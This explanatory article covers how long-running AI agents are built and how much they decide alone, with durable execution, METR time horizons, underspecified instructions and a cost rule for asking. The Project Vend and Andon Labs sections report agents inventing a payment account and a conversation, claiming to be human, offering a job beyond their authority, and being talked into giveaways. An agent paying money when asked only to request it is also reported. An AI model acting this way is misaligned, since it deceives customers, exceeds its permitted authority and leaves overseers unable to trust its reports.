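# AI agents that work for days on a user's behalf: how they are deployed and how much they should decide alone

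## What a long-running agent is and what it means to delegate to one

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The tools are software that lets it act outside the conversation, for example by searching a mailbox, changing a calendar entry, running code or paying a bill. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that the field has no agreed definition of an agent, but Anthropic's own working definition is close to this one.

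A long-running agent pursues a goal over days or weeks, and spends much of that time waiting for people or other systems. Users delegate to it roughly as they would to an assistant. They write a sentence or two, turn to something else, and expect to come back to a finished job. Such a short instruction leaves many questions open, and each time the agent reaches one, it can decide for itself or ask the user. Companies already sell such agents, but there is no consensus on how much the agents should decide alone.

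### How an agent works

Kiran Prakash of the software consultancy Thoughtworks writes in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) that most agents run on the same loop, whether they write code, like Anthropic's Claude Code, or act as personal assistants, like OpenClaw.

Suppose a user writes "Move my dentist appointment to next week." The model receives that request, a description of each tool it can use, and a record of what has happened so far, which starts empty. It outputs a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to put into it, such as the calendar search with next week's dates. Software runs the search and adds the resulting list of free hours to the record. The model then processes the whole record again and outputs the next call, perhaps a search of the mailbox for the dentist's address and after that an email proposing Tuesday at ten. The loop ends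 when the model outputs a final answer instead of another call. The model can also stop partway and output a clarifying question, so that the user can settle an open point before the agent acts.

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, give this a compact notation. The context at any step is a triple (q, D, h), where q is the user's request, D is the documentation of the tools, and h is the history:

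h = ⟨((t₁, a₁), o₁), ((t₂, a₂), o₂), …, ((tₖ, aₖ), oₖ)⟩

Each entry pairs a tool t and its parameter values a with the outcome o. The notation shows how little information the agent has. The model has to guess what the dentist's patient thinks about early mornings unless that information is in q, D or h, or in another source the builders have added, such as a long-term memory.

The model only produces text. The harness, which some researchers call the "scaffold", is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and enforces its permissions. Because the harness carries out actions such as sending an email, it is also the natural place for limits. A permission is a rule about which tools the agent may use and on what. For example, the agent may read the whole mailbox but write only to people in the address book. With an approval prompt, the harness shows the user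 a particular action and waits for a yes before carrying it out. Under auto-approval, the harness doesn't wait. Claude Code's default settings make the user approve each action by hand, according to Anthropic, and a user who tires of this can switch to full auto-approval.

Approval prompts and clarifying questions can look alike on a screen, but an approval prompt appears after the model has picked an action, which the user then accepts or refuses. A clarifying question comes earlier, while the choice is still open, and only if the model produces one. Switching on auto-approval turns off the prompts, but the user may still get questions.

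### Two meanings of "long"

After emailing the dentist, the agent has nothing to do until the practice replies two days later that Tuesday is full, but Wednesday at eight or Friday at four would work. The job has now lasted more than two days, and the agent has been busy for perhaps a minute of that time. Business jobs can take longer. Prakash describes an agent that orders stock from suppliers. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. To continue through crashes and restarts, such a job needs durable execution, a way of running software that records each completed step so that work can resume.

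In news about AI progress, "long" usually refers to how long a task takes a skilled human, not how long an agent runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for models, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method as it stood before the latest update. For most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

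The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model may consistently succeed at some and consistently fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's latest figures, dated 20 November 2026, were presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, models could finish tasks that take a human about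 an hour.

The doubling time is more certain than the work-week figure. Human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error of that size applied to the newest figure, the 40-hour work week could be anywhere from about 17 to about 92 hours.

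According to METR, the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so even an exact figure would not show how long a product runs. METR also says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model may therefore finish a work week's worth of programming in a fraction of that time. The dentist errand, by contrast, involves ten minutes of human effort spread over most of a week.

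METR's main tasks also leave out much of what makes delegation hard. They are self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. Anthropic describes the setting as idealized, with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. An agent in that setting rarely has to work out what someone meant. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can complete a big technical job, but weak evidence that it will notice when an instruction leaves something out.

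The November update moved towards messier work, and models did worse on it. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models are improving on this task. METR graded Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Designing an evaluation is different from working out what a user wants, so this is only weak evidence of how well agents do the latter. Newsroom America also reported a finding from OpenAI that is more relevant to delegation. OpenAI's models do worse on the real tasks that its employees assign them than on the easier, more checkable ones in METR's original suite.

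### Ability, permission and request

A time horizon measures an agent's ability, which determines very little about what the agent should do in a given job. The agent with the dentist errand is able to read, write and delete email, but its permissions may cover only reading and writing, and the user has asked it only to move one appointment. Those permissions would let it write to the practice to complain about last year's bill, but the complaint would be outside the scope of the instruction, meaning the set of objects and actions that the instruction covers. Users and builders set permissions in advance for whole classes of action, whereas scope changes with every request.

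She and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel. The agent instead calls the money-transfer tool and pays Daniel $30. The tool is valid and the agent has access to it, so a permissions check alone could find nothing wrong. The error appears only when someone compares the action with the request. They propose a guardrail, a separate check that runs after the model proposes an action and before the action is executed. It allows the action only if it can trace the choice of tool, the values in the call, and the reading of the request back to the context. Otherwise, it can block the action and ask the user about it.

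Giving an agent wide permissions is not the same as instructing it to use them. A user who turns on auto-approval to avoid approving forty harmless calendar searches has not told the agent to cancel appointments.

### Instructions that leave something open

An instruction is underspecified if, even with the available context, it does not settle which actions the user wants. She and colleagues distinguish this from ambiguity, which is a property of language. "Move my meeting with Chris" is ambiguous if the user works with two Chrises, but it is not underspecified if only one of them is in the calendar, because the agent can look that up. "Move my dentist appointment to next week" has a single meaning in English, but it is underspecified because it does not settle the day.

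Because context matters, an instruction can also become underspecified during a job. A user who writes "Tuesday at ten" has fully specified the time, but the instruction no longer covers the situation once the practice replies that Tuesday is full. In Prakash's stock-ordering example, a supplier may reply to an order with a question or a higher price, or may never reply at all. The user could not, or at least would not, have written instructions for all of these cases in advance.

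Sometimes the request is clear but the agent is missing a fact. For example, the practice may ask for the patient's insurance number, which is not in the mailbox. There is one right answer, and the gap is easy to see because a field on the form is empty. An agent can often find such a fact elsewhere without asking anyone. The danger is that the model may fill the field with an invented value, an error that She and colleagues class as a wrong parameter.

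A request with several valid readings is harder to catch. In an example from the same paper, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request without saying how. That might mean paying it, rejecting it, or telling the user about it, and the agent simply pays. The payment can be wrong even if every field is correct. More searching may not help, because the user may be the only source of the answer and may not have thought about it yet. She and colleagues say the agent should have listed the pending requests and asked what to do with them.

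### Two ways to get it wrong

At an open point an agent can act when it should have asked, or ask when it should have acted.

Suppose the practice offers Wednesday at eight or Friday at four. The agent sees that Wednesday morning is empty in the calendar and accepts that slot. But the user walks a child to school at eight, which isn't in the calendar. The practice charges for late changes, so the user pays a fee that the agent could have avoided by asking one short question.

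Now suppose the original message had ended with "any time is fine", but the agent still asks whether Wednesday or Friday would be better. The user is in meetings all day and doesn't see the question until the evening, after the practice has given both slots away. A question's interruption cost is the attention it takes from the user and the delay it adds to the task. In a live chat the delay may be a few seconds, because the user is sitting there, but with a long-running agent it can be much longer, because the user delegated the job in order to do something else.

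If an agent's judgement stays the same, asking more readily will mean fewer wrong assumptions but more needless interruptions. Better judgement can reduce one error without increasing the other. She and colleagues measured both errors by comparing their guardrail with a simpler check, in which a language model just judges whether an action looks right. They used two collections of agent tasks, Agent-SafetyBench and WorkBench, and 11 underlying models. On Agent-SafetyBench, the simpler check misjudged 44.3% of misaligned runs (runs in which the agent's action departed from what the user wanted), and the guardrail misjudged 2.1%. On WorkBench, the figures were 32.4% and 18.7%. Needless interventions on properly aligned runs did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and on WorkBench runs that had completed their task, interventions fell from 31.2% to 13.0%.

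That last pair of numbers depends on whether runs are scored by their outcome or by what the agent had to go on at the time. An agent that picks one of two interpretations and happens to be right will complete its task. If the user had been free at eight on Wednesday, for example, accepting the slot would have looked like excellent service. By She and colleagues' definition, the agent has still gone wrong, because nothing in the context supported its choice. Intervening in such a run is therefore a mistake by the first standard and correct by the second.

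## How an agent keeps working for weeks: a stock-ordering design and Anthropic's shop

Prakash's *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* describes Stock Replenisher, an agent that keeps a manufacturer supplied with parts. Each part has a safety stock, a reserve against changes in demand and slow deliveries. When stock falls below that level, the agent begins a purchase, which the procurement manager must approve. During the long waits for people and deliveries, the agent's process may restart, a call to a supplier may fail, and a message may arrive late, twice or never.

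Prakash expects such agents to take on work that businesses have left undone because it would occupy someone's attention for weeks. An agent is less useful for this if it keeps asking the manager questions, so the design has to let it handle most problems alone.

### Resuming after a crash

Durable execution deals with the restarts. As the agent's program runs, the software underneath it (the runtime) stores the result of every step that touches the outside world. Suppose a factory runs short of a bracket on a Friday. With invented numbers, the record that evening might look like this:

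| Step | Stored result |
|---|---|
| 1. Check the stock | 180 brackets, below the safety stock of 200 |
| 2. Get a quote from Supplier A | $2.10 each |
| 3. Get a quote from Supplier B | $2.40 each |
| 4. Have the model choose | 1,000 brackets from Supplier A |
| 5. Ask the manager to approve | Request sent at 15:10 |
| 6. Wait for the manager's answer | None yet |
| 7. Place the order | None yet |
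| 8. Wait for delivery | None yet |

On Saturday the server reboots, which ends the agent's process. A new process runs the program again from the first line. At step 1 the runtime finds a stored result and returns it instead of querying the warehouse. It does the same for steps 2 to 5, so the agent doesn't ask the suppliers for quotes or message the manager again. Step 6 has no stored result, so the program goes back to waiting there.

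Replay works only if the program takes the same path every time. Ordinary code does this when given the same inputs, but a language model may not. Johann Schleier-Smith of Temporal, which makes durable-execution software, told the MLOps Community that a model call is the obvious case for a separate, recorded step. Without that record, the model in the bracket example might be called again on Saturday and choose Supplier B while the manager was still reviewing a request to buy from Supplier A.

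Many agent frameworks use the same name for a weaker method, which saves a snapshot of the agent's state at certain points and restarts from the last one. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) describes a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after the email, a restart from the snapshot repeats the call and the email before writing to the database, whereas a runtime that records each completed action continues with the database write. The post appeared on the blog of Restate, which makes such a runtime, but the difference follows from the two designs.

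No process has to keep running while the manager thinks, because the runtime stores what the program is waiting for and resumes the program when the answer comes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long-running agents that also relies on a stored log. In an early version, the harness, the log and the agent's working files shared one container, so the whole job was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the log outside the container so that a new harness can fetch it after a crash and continue from the last event. Salesforce has its own runtime for long-horizon agents, and Microsoft's Autopilot works on a computer in the cloud.

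### How one order becomes two

On Monday the manager approves the purchase and the agent sends the order. The supplier's system accepts it, but the agent's process stops before the runtime has stored the reply. Step 7 still has no recorded result, so the next process repeats it and orders another 1,000 brackets.

The companies that make these runtimes warn about this. Cloudflare notes that interrupted steps can run again. In *Durable Task in the Real World* (2026), Tamir Dresher of Microsoft tells developers not to assume that a complete history means each outside action happened exactly once. Dresher's later post, *Introducing Azure Durable Task for LangGraph agents* (2026), gives the guarantee as "at least once".

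The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the buyer's software attaches to a request. The supplier's system stores the label with the order. If a second request arrives with the same label, the system returns the first result and doesn't create another order. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) credits the payments company Stripe with adopting the method years ago and calls it a basic requirement for any service that handles money.

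The supplier's system has to make this check. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to record completed operations and check the record before repeating one. That catches many duplicates, but it would miss the second bracket order, because the process stopped before recording anything. With suppliers that take orders by email and have no such keys, the agent should search the sent mail or ask the supplier before ordering again.

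As tianpan.co points out, the method relies on software repeating a failed request exactly, which older software did. A model that receives an error message may retry on its own, with different wording or a rounder quantity. The runtime treats this as a new step, so if the key belongs to the step, the supplier receives a new key and accepts a second order. The key should therefore belong to the purchase (this shortage of this bracket), however many calls the model makes. tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026) also describes how retries can multiply when the model, the library that makes the call and the workflow engine all retry independently. With three attempts at each level, one purchase could produce 27 calls.

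### Outcomes the agent never sees

Prakash writes in a heading that "Durable is not the same as correct". Even a perfect record contains only what the agent learned at each step, which may have been wrong.

For example, a charge may have gone through even though the payment request timed out, so Dresher stresses that a timeout is not a refusal. The runtime can schedule another attempt, but only the payment ledger can show whether one is needed.

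A missing reply is harder to handle than an error. If the supplier never confirms the bracket order, no call has failed, so the runtime has nothing to retry and the agent keeps waiting while the factory runs out of brackets. Airbyte, a data software company, recommends giving every wait a time limit and a next step. Purchasing software already does this with human approvers. Coupa, for example, repeats reminders at set intervals and can pass a document to the next approver.

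### When Monday's approval should no longer count

Suppose the supplier's ordering system is down when the manager approves the purchase on Monday. By the time it comes back on Thursday, the price has risen from $2.10 to $2.35. The record still contains the old price and the manager's approval, and replay returns both, however old they are. Unless the builders have added a step that fetches the price again after the wait, the agent will place the order based on the old price and find out about the increase from the invoice.

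The manager approved a particular purchase for a particular reason, so the approval should lapse if a fact behind it has changed in a way that could alter the decision. A three-day delay does not cancel it by itself, but by Thursday the price may be higher, the delivery date later or the quote out of date. The factory may have found a pallet of brackets and no longer need to buy any. The approval should also lapse if the manager has withdrawn it or lost the authority to spend the money. In Dresher's division of labour, the runtime maintains the wait, while the application is responsible for authorisation and the decision itself.

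The harness can store the exact terms the manager saw, fetch the current ones just before ordering, and compare them. If they match, the agent orders. If they don't, it asks about the difference: "The brackets now cost $2,350 instead of $2,100. Still go ahead?" A fall to $2.00 would also change the terms, but few managers would want a message about it. The manager can avoid the second question by approving a range at the start, such as "up to $2,400, until Friday". Thursday's price is then within the approval, and the agent needs to ask only if the price goes above the limit or Friday passes.

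### New code and missing memories

Over three weeks the builders will probably update the agent's software, perhaps while an order is still open. Van Dongen gives the example of a fraud tool that scores transactions from 0 to 10 until an update changes the scale to 0 to 100. An agent that received a 10 before the update and resumes after it will treat the highest possible risk as a low one, and no error message will appear. Van Dongen's remedy is to let each job finish on the version it started with, but then a fault in the old version stays in every open job until the job ends.

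A change of model can cause trouble too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The engineers added resets to the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early, so the resets were useless with that model.

The stored record can hold every message from a three-week job, but the messages may not all fit in the model's context window. The harness therefore has to shorten the history, for instance by replacing old messages with a summary or deleting old tool results. Anthropic warns that nobody can easily tell in advance which details a later step will need. Suppose the manager wrote on the second day that Supplier B's last batch was faulty, and the summary leaves this out. On the fifteenth day the model may choose Supplier B, even though the warning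 is still in storage.

Anthropic's service keeps the full log outside the context window, and the harness can fetch any part of it. The agent can therefore recover information that is no longer in its context, but only if something prompts it to look.

### Project Vend

Stock Replenisher has a narrow goal and a manager who approves the price. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a much broader task, running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The prompt told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make profits by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published prompt has a placeholder instead of the starting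 balance.

The agent, which the staff called Claudius, could search the web, send emails, change prices and talk to customers over the messaging service Slack. It also had tools for keeping notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the context window. Andon Labs charged it an hourly fee for restocking the shelves but answered questions for free. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

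Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused orders for sensitive items. When someone requested a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly located two sellers. But the shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, which became popular after an employee asked for one as a joke. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

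Customers also talked Claudius into giving discounts, and sometimes into giving things away. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

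Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second attempt, first with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later with Sonnet 4.5. The team gave Claudius a customer database, a proper web browser, reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Losing weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

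The team also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash's management. Another agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful.

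Claudius still made mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. Anthropic then lent the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where reporters persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

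### A shop and a café in 2026

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses within about a year. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. By August the store, Andon Market, had made sales but no profit. Schäfer found in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that it was still losing money in September, though its employees were content.

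Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Over several months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal action. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna found the policy and recommended dismissal. Humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

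*On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, mostly alone, and turning to its human "Board" when a tool breaks, a capability is missing or the strategy is uncertain. This is weak evidence of how Luna behaves, because it is the agent's own account. Even if Luna followed this rule perfectly, the rule would not have helped with the late employee. No tool had broken, and Luna had no doubt to report because it had forgotten there was a policy to apply.

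Andon Labs put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that less than a month after opening in mid-April, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. The purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). The baristas put the oddest deliveries on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

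Set-up costs may explain some of the early spending, but the café was still unprofitable in November. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, 2026). No human manager ran a similar café for comparison, so Mona's decisions may not account for all of the losses, and the individual mistakes are better evidence about the agent than the losses are.

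### Where the errors came from

The best explanation for the sales below cost is that Claudius had weak tools. In its first phase, it had no system that showed what it had paid for each item. After Anthropic added one, weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also changed the model and the instructions, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the inventory system. Anthropic considers the mandatory checks of price and delivery time among its most effective changes.

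Mona's surplus gloves were probably the result of a memory problem. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that Mona forgets its earlier orders once they drop out of the context window, as Landymore recounts. A simple remedy would be to show the model a list of everything on order before each purchase. Luna had the policy in its memory, and the search worked as soon as someone asked for it, but nothing had triggered a search before then. A harness could do that by bringing up the staff rules each time an employee is late.

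Claudius made errors of judgement when it turned down $100 for a $15 six-pack and when it broke its promise to end the discounts. Better tools would not have prevented them, and the breadth of the goal did not cause them, since the prompt asked for profit and both decisions plainly reduced it. Anthropic suspects that the errors stem from training models to be helpful, which led the agents to treat customers as a friend would. The chief executive had the same weakness because it ran on the same underlying model. A second copy of a model is therefore a poor substitute for a human in approving the first one's decisions, at least for errors that both copies tend to make.

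The problems with the onion contract and the security job have more to do with the goal, because "make a profit" does not settle whether the agent may hire people or agree to a new type of contract. A human shopkeeper might reasonably do either. Better judgement would also have helped, since Claudius could have asked before making an offer. In both cases an employee had to point out the problem.

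The human overseers kept some decisions for themselves. In the second phase, Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so that a human would check every purchase, and Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at Luna's shop. Because such limits apply to a whole class of actions, the people who set them do not need to foresee each odd request. But a limit on payments does not cover promises, so Claudius could still agree to a price for the onions in a Slack message, even though it could not have paid for them without a human.

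## Why "book me flights" is a hard instruction

Claudius and Luna had whole businesses to run, so their instructions inevitably left a lot open. "Book me flights" describes one small errand, but an airline can't issue a ticket without an exact passenger, date, flight and fare. *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026) quotes an executive at the travel technology company Travelport, who says that an assistant asked for a trip to New York "can't drop you in Philly" and treat that as close enough.

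### What the three words leave open

Suppose the user's calendar shows a conference in Lisbon from Tuesday to Thursday next month, and their mailbox contains receipts from earlier trips. The agent can search both before it asks the user anything.

| Open point | What a search may turn up | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | The user's name and passport details | Whether a partner is coming too |
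| Dates | The days of the conference | Whether to stay for the weekend |
| Airports | The airport the user normally leaves from | Whether a cheaper one an hour further away would do |
| Budget | What the user paid on earlier trips | What this trip is worth to the user |
| Stops | Ten direct flights in a row | Whether saving $150 would justify a stop |
| Cabin | Economy every time | Whether an overnight flight is an exception |
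| Baggage | Hand luggage on short trips | Whether the user has a display stand to carry |
| Refundability | Perhaps a past cancellation | How likely this trip is to fall through |
| Loyalty scheme | A membership number | How much extra the user would pay for the points |
| Whose money | Old expense claims | Whether the employer is paying this time |
| "Book" | What the user accepted after earlier requests | Whether to buy a ticket or only propose one |

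Searching a user's records works well for stable facts and long-standing habits, but badly for plans the user hasn't written down and trade-offs the user has never faced. Even a strong habit can mislead, because receipts show what someone chose but not what else was on offer. Someone who has booked ten direct flights may hate changing planes, or may never have seen a one-stop flight that was cheap enough.

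Models also make poor use of the evidence they do have. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which a model has to infer a user's preferences from earlier choices of flight. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, describe the task as having five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and then finds out which one the user preferred. An ideal reasoner would update its beliefs about the user after every round using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

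Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, agreed with the ideal reasoner about a third of the time, no better than random picks. After training on the ideal reasoner's recommendations, it agreed 84% of the time, so the past choices contained useful information that the untrained model had missed. Larger and newer models may do better without such training. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that untrained models often take shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

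Planning a trip from a user's past actions gets harder as the history gets longer. In *Behavior2Trip*, Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated traveller's clicks, favourites and bookings and asked for a complete travel plan. The hardest cases had about 67 past actions, some of them idle browsing. GPT-4.1, by now an old model, met every requirement in only 0.5% of those cases. The requirements also covered things like format and feasibility, so misread preferences explain only part of the failure.

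Where neither the user nor the records settle a point, the model follows its own preferences. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 picked rooms that cost $247 a night on average, while Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini picked rooms at $393. Models from the same family also differed. For one extra point of review score, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, would pay about $500. The dollar values depend on how the test presents the options, but the ranking of the models held up. Five weak models mostly took whichever hotel was listed first. A company that moves its booking agent to a cheaper model could therefore change what its customers buy, even if their requests stay the same.

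### How small doubts add up

Suppose the agent has to guess eight of the points in the table, and each guess is 90% likely to be right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all eight are right is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So an agent that is fairly sure of every detail will probably still get at least one wrong. To be 90% sure of the whole booking, it would have to be about 98.7% sure of each detail.

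Real guesses are rarely independent. The dates, the destination and the payer may all depend on whether the user means the Lisbon conference. If the eight guesses were either all right or all wrong, they would all be right 90% of the time. These links also make questions more useful, because asking "Is this for the Lisbon conference?" could settle several points.

Some gaps in what the agent knows are harmless. If every suitable fare includes a suitcase, for example, the agent can book without knowing whether the user has luggage. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies this idea in a test called Ask2Decide, in which an agent plans something for a person who knows facts that are missing from the records. Software calculates how much worse the plan could turn out if a given fact stays unknown. The test also includes facts that make no difference to the plan, which a good agent doesn't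 ask about.

### Why a longer instruction still has gaps

Writing a page instead of three words would help, but economists and lawyers have long known that it can't close every gap. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. In theory, someone who hires a helper could write a complete contingent contract, which specifies the helper's actions and pay in every possible situation. In practice nobody can, because people fail to foresee some situations and can't describe others clearly, and past a certain point the drafting costs more than it is worth. Writing a page of travel instructions could easily take longer than booking the flight.

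Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. The parties do not intend delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the contract mentions neither. A full page of instructions for the Lisbon trip could likewise omit what to do if an airline drops its direct route. Extra detail can also raise new questions. Mills points out that a request to book within company policy does not specify whose policy applies or which restrictions govern the booking.

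People sometimes leave gaps in instructions or agreements on purpose. When they expect to know more later, they may sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it. Similarly, a traveller who doesn't yet know when the last conference session ends has good reason to leave the return flight open. The agent should ask about that flight later rather than guess on the first day.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a person and a robot that are both rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the person walks around it, knowing that breaking it would have consequences. The robot, whose reward doesn't account for vases, knocks it over. Their argument concerns reward functions, the scores used to train AI systems, but *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*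 (2025) makes a similar argument for language models.

An instruction to book flights has implied terms too. Hardly any traveller would think to forbid a 14-hour layover that saves $5, and a sensible agent would avoid it anyway. But the agent can't work out from custom or common sense whether this traveller would rather leave at seven or at ten, because both are reasonable times to fly. It has to find evidence about the user, ask, or guess.

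### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, L the loss from a wrong booking, and c the interruption cost of a question. If the agent books at once, it loses nothing with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks first, and the answer settles the matter, the cost is c whatever the answer is. The agent should therefore ask when

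(1 − p)L > c

which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

Suppose a wrong ticket would cost the user $400 and a question costs $5. The agent should then ask whenever it is less than 98.75% sure (1 − 5/400 = 0.9875). If a mistake would cost only $20, perhaps because the airline charges a small change fee, the threshold falls to 75%. An agent that is 90% sure should ask in the first case, because guessing has an expected loss of $40, which is more than the $5 question. It should go ahead in the second, where the expected loss is only $2. A fixed instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" would be wrong in one of these cases.

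The rule is a special case of one in Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had helped to build LookOut, a program that scanned emails in Microsoft Outlook and offered to put meetings in the calendar. For each email, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and compared the averages:

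- Acting: p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)
- Asking: p · u(ask, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(ask, unwanted)

If a correct action counts as 0, a wrong one as −L and a question always as −c, asking is better than acting exactly when (1 − p)L > c. A similar formula applies to doing nothing, so LookOut had two thresholds: it did nothing when p was low, asked when p was in the middle, and acted when p was high. Someone who writes "book me flights" wants flights, so the booking agent needs only the threshold between asking and acting. LookOut also let users set the thresholds. A traveller could do something similar by telling the agent to ask about any choice that might waste more than $50.

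So far, asking has only taken up the user's attention. Suppose it is 11 p.m., the user is asleep until 7 a.m., and there is a 30% chance that the fare will rise by $60 before then. Waiting has an expected cost of $18, which raises c, the cost of asking, from $5 to $23. If a mistake would cost $400, the agent should now ask only if it is less than 94.25% sure. It shouldn't ask at all about a $20 mistake, because asking would cost more.

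The same question would have cost $5 at nine in the evening. An agent that expects the user to be away should therefore look for gaps in its instructions early and ask about them together. The timing of a question affects the user's attention as well as the fare. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research which found that the result of a task depends on when an interruption comes. Horvitz measured how long people looked at an email before they wanted help with it, and LookOut delayed its offers of help to match.

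### When the numbers are wrong

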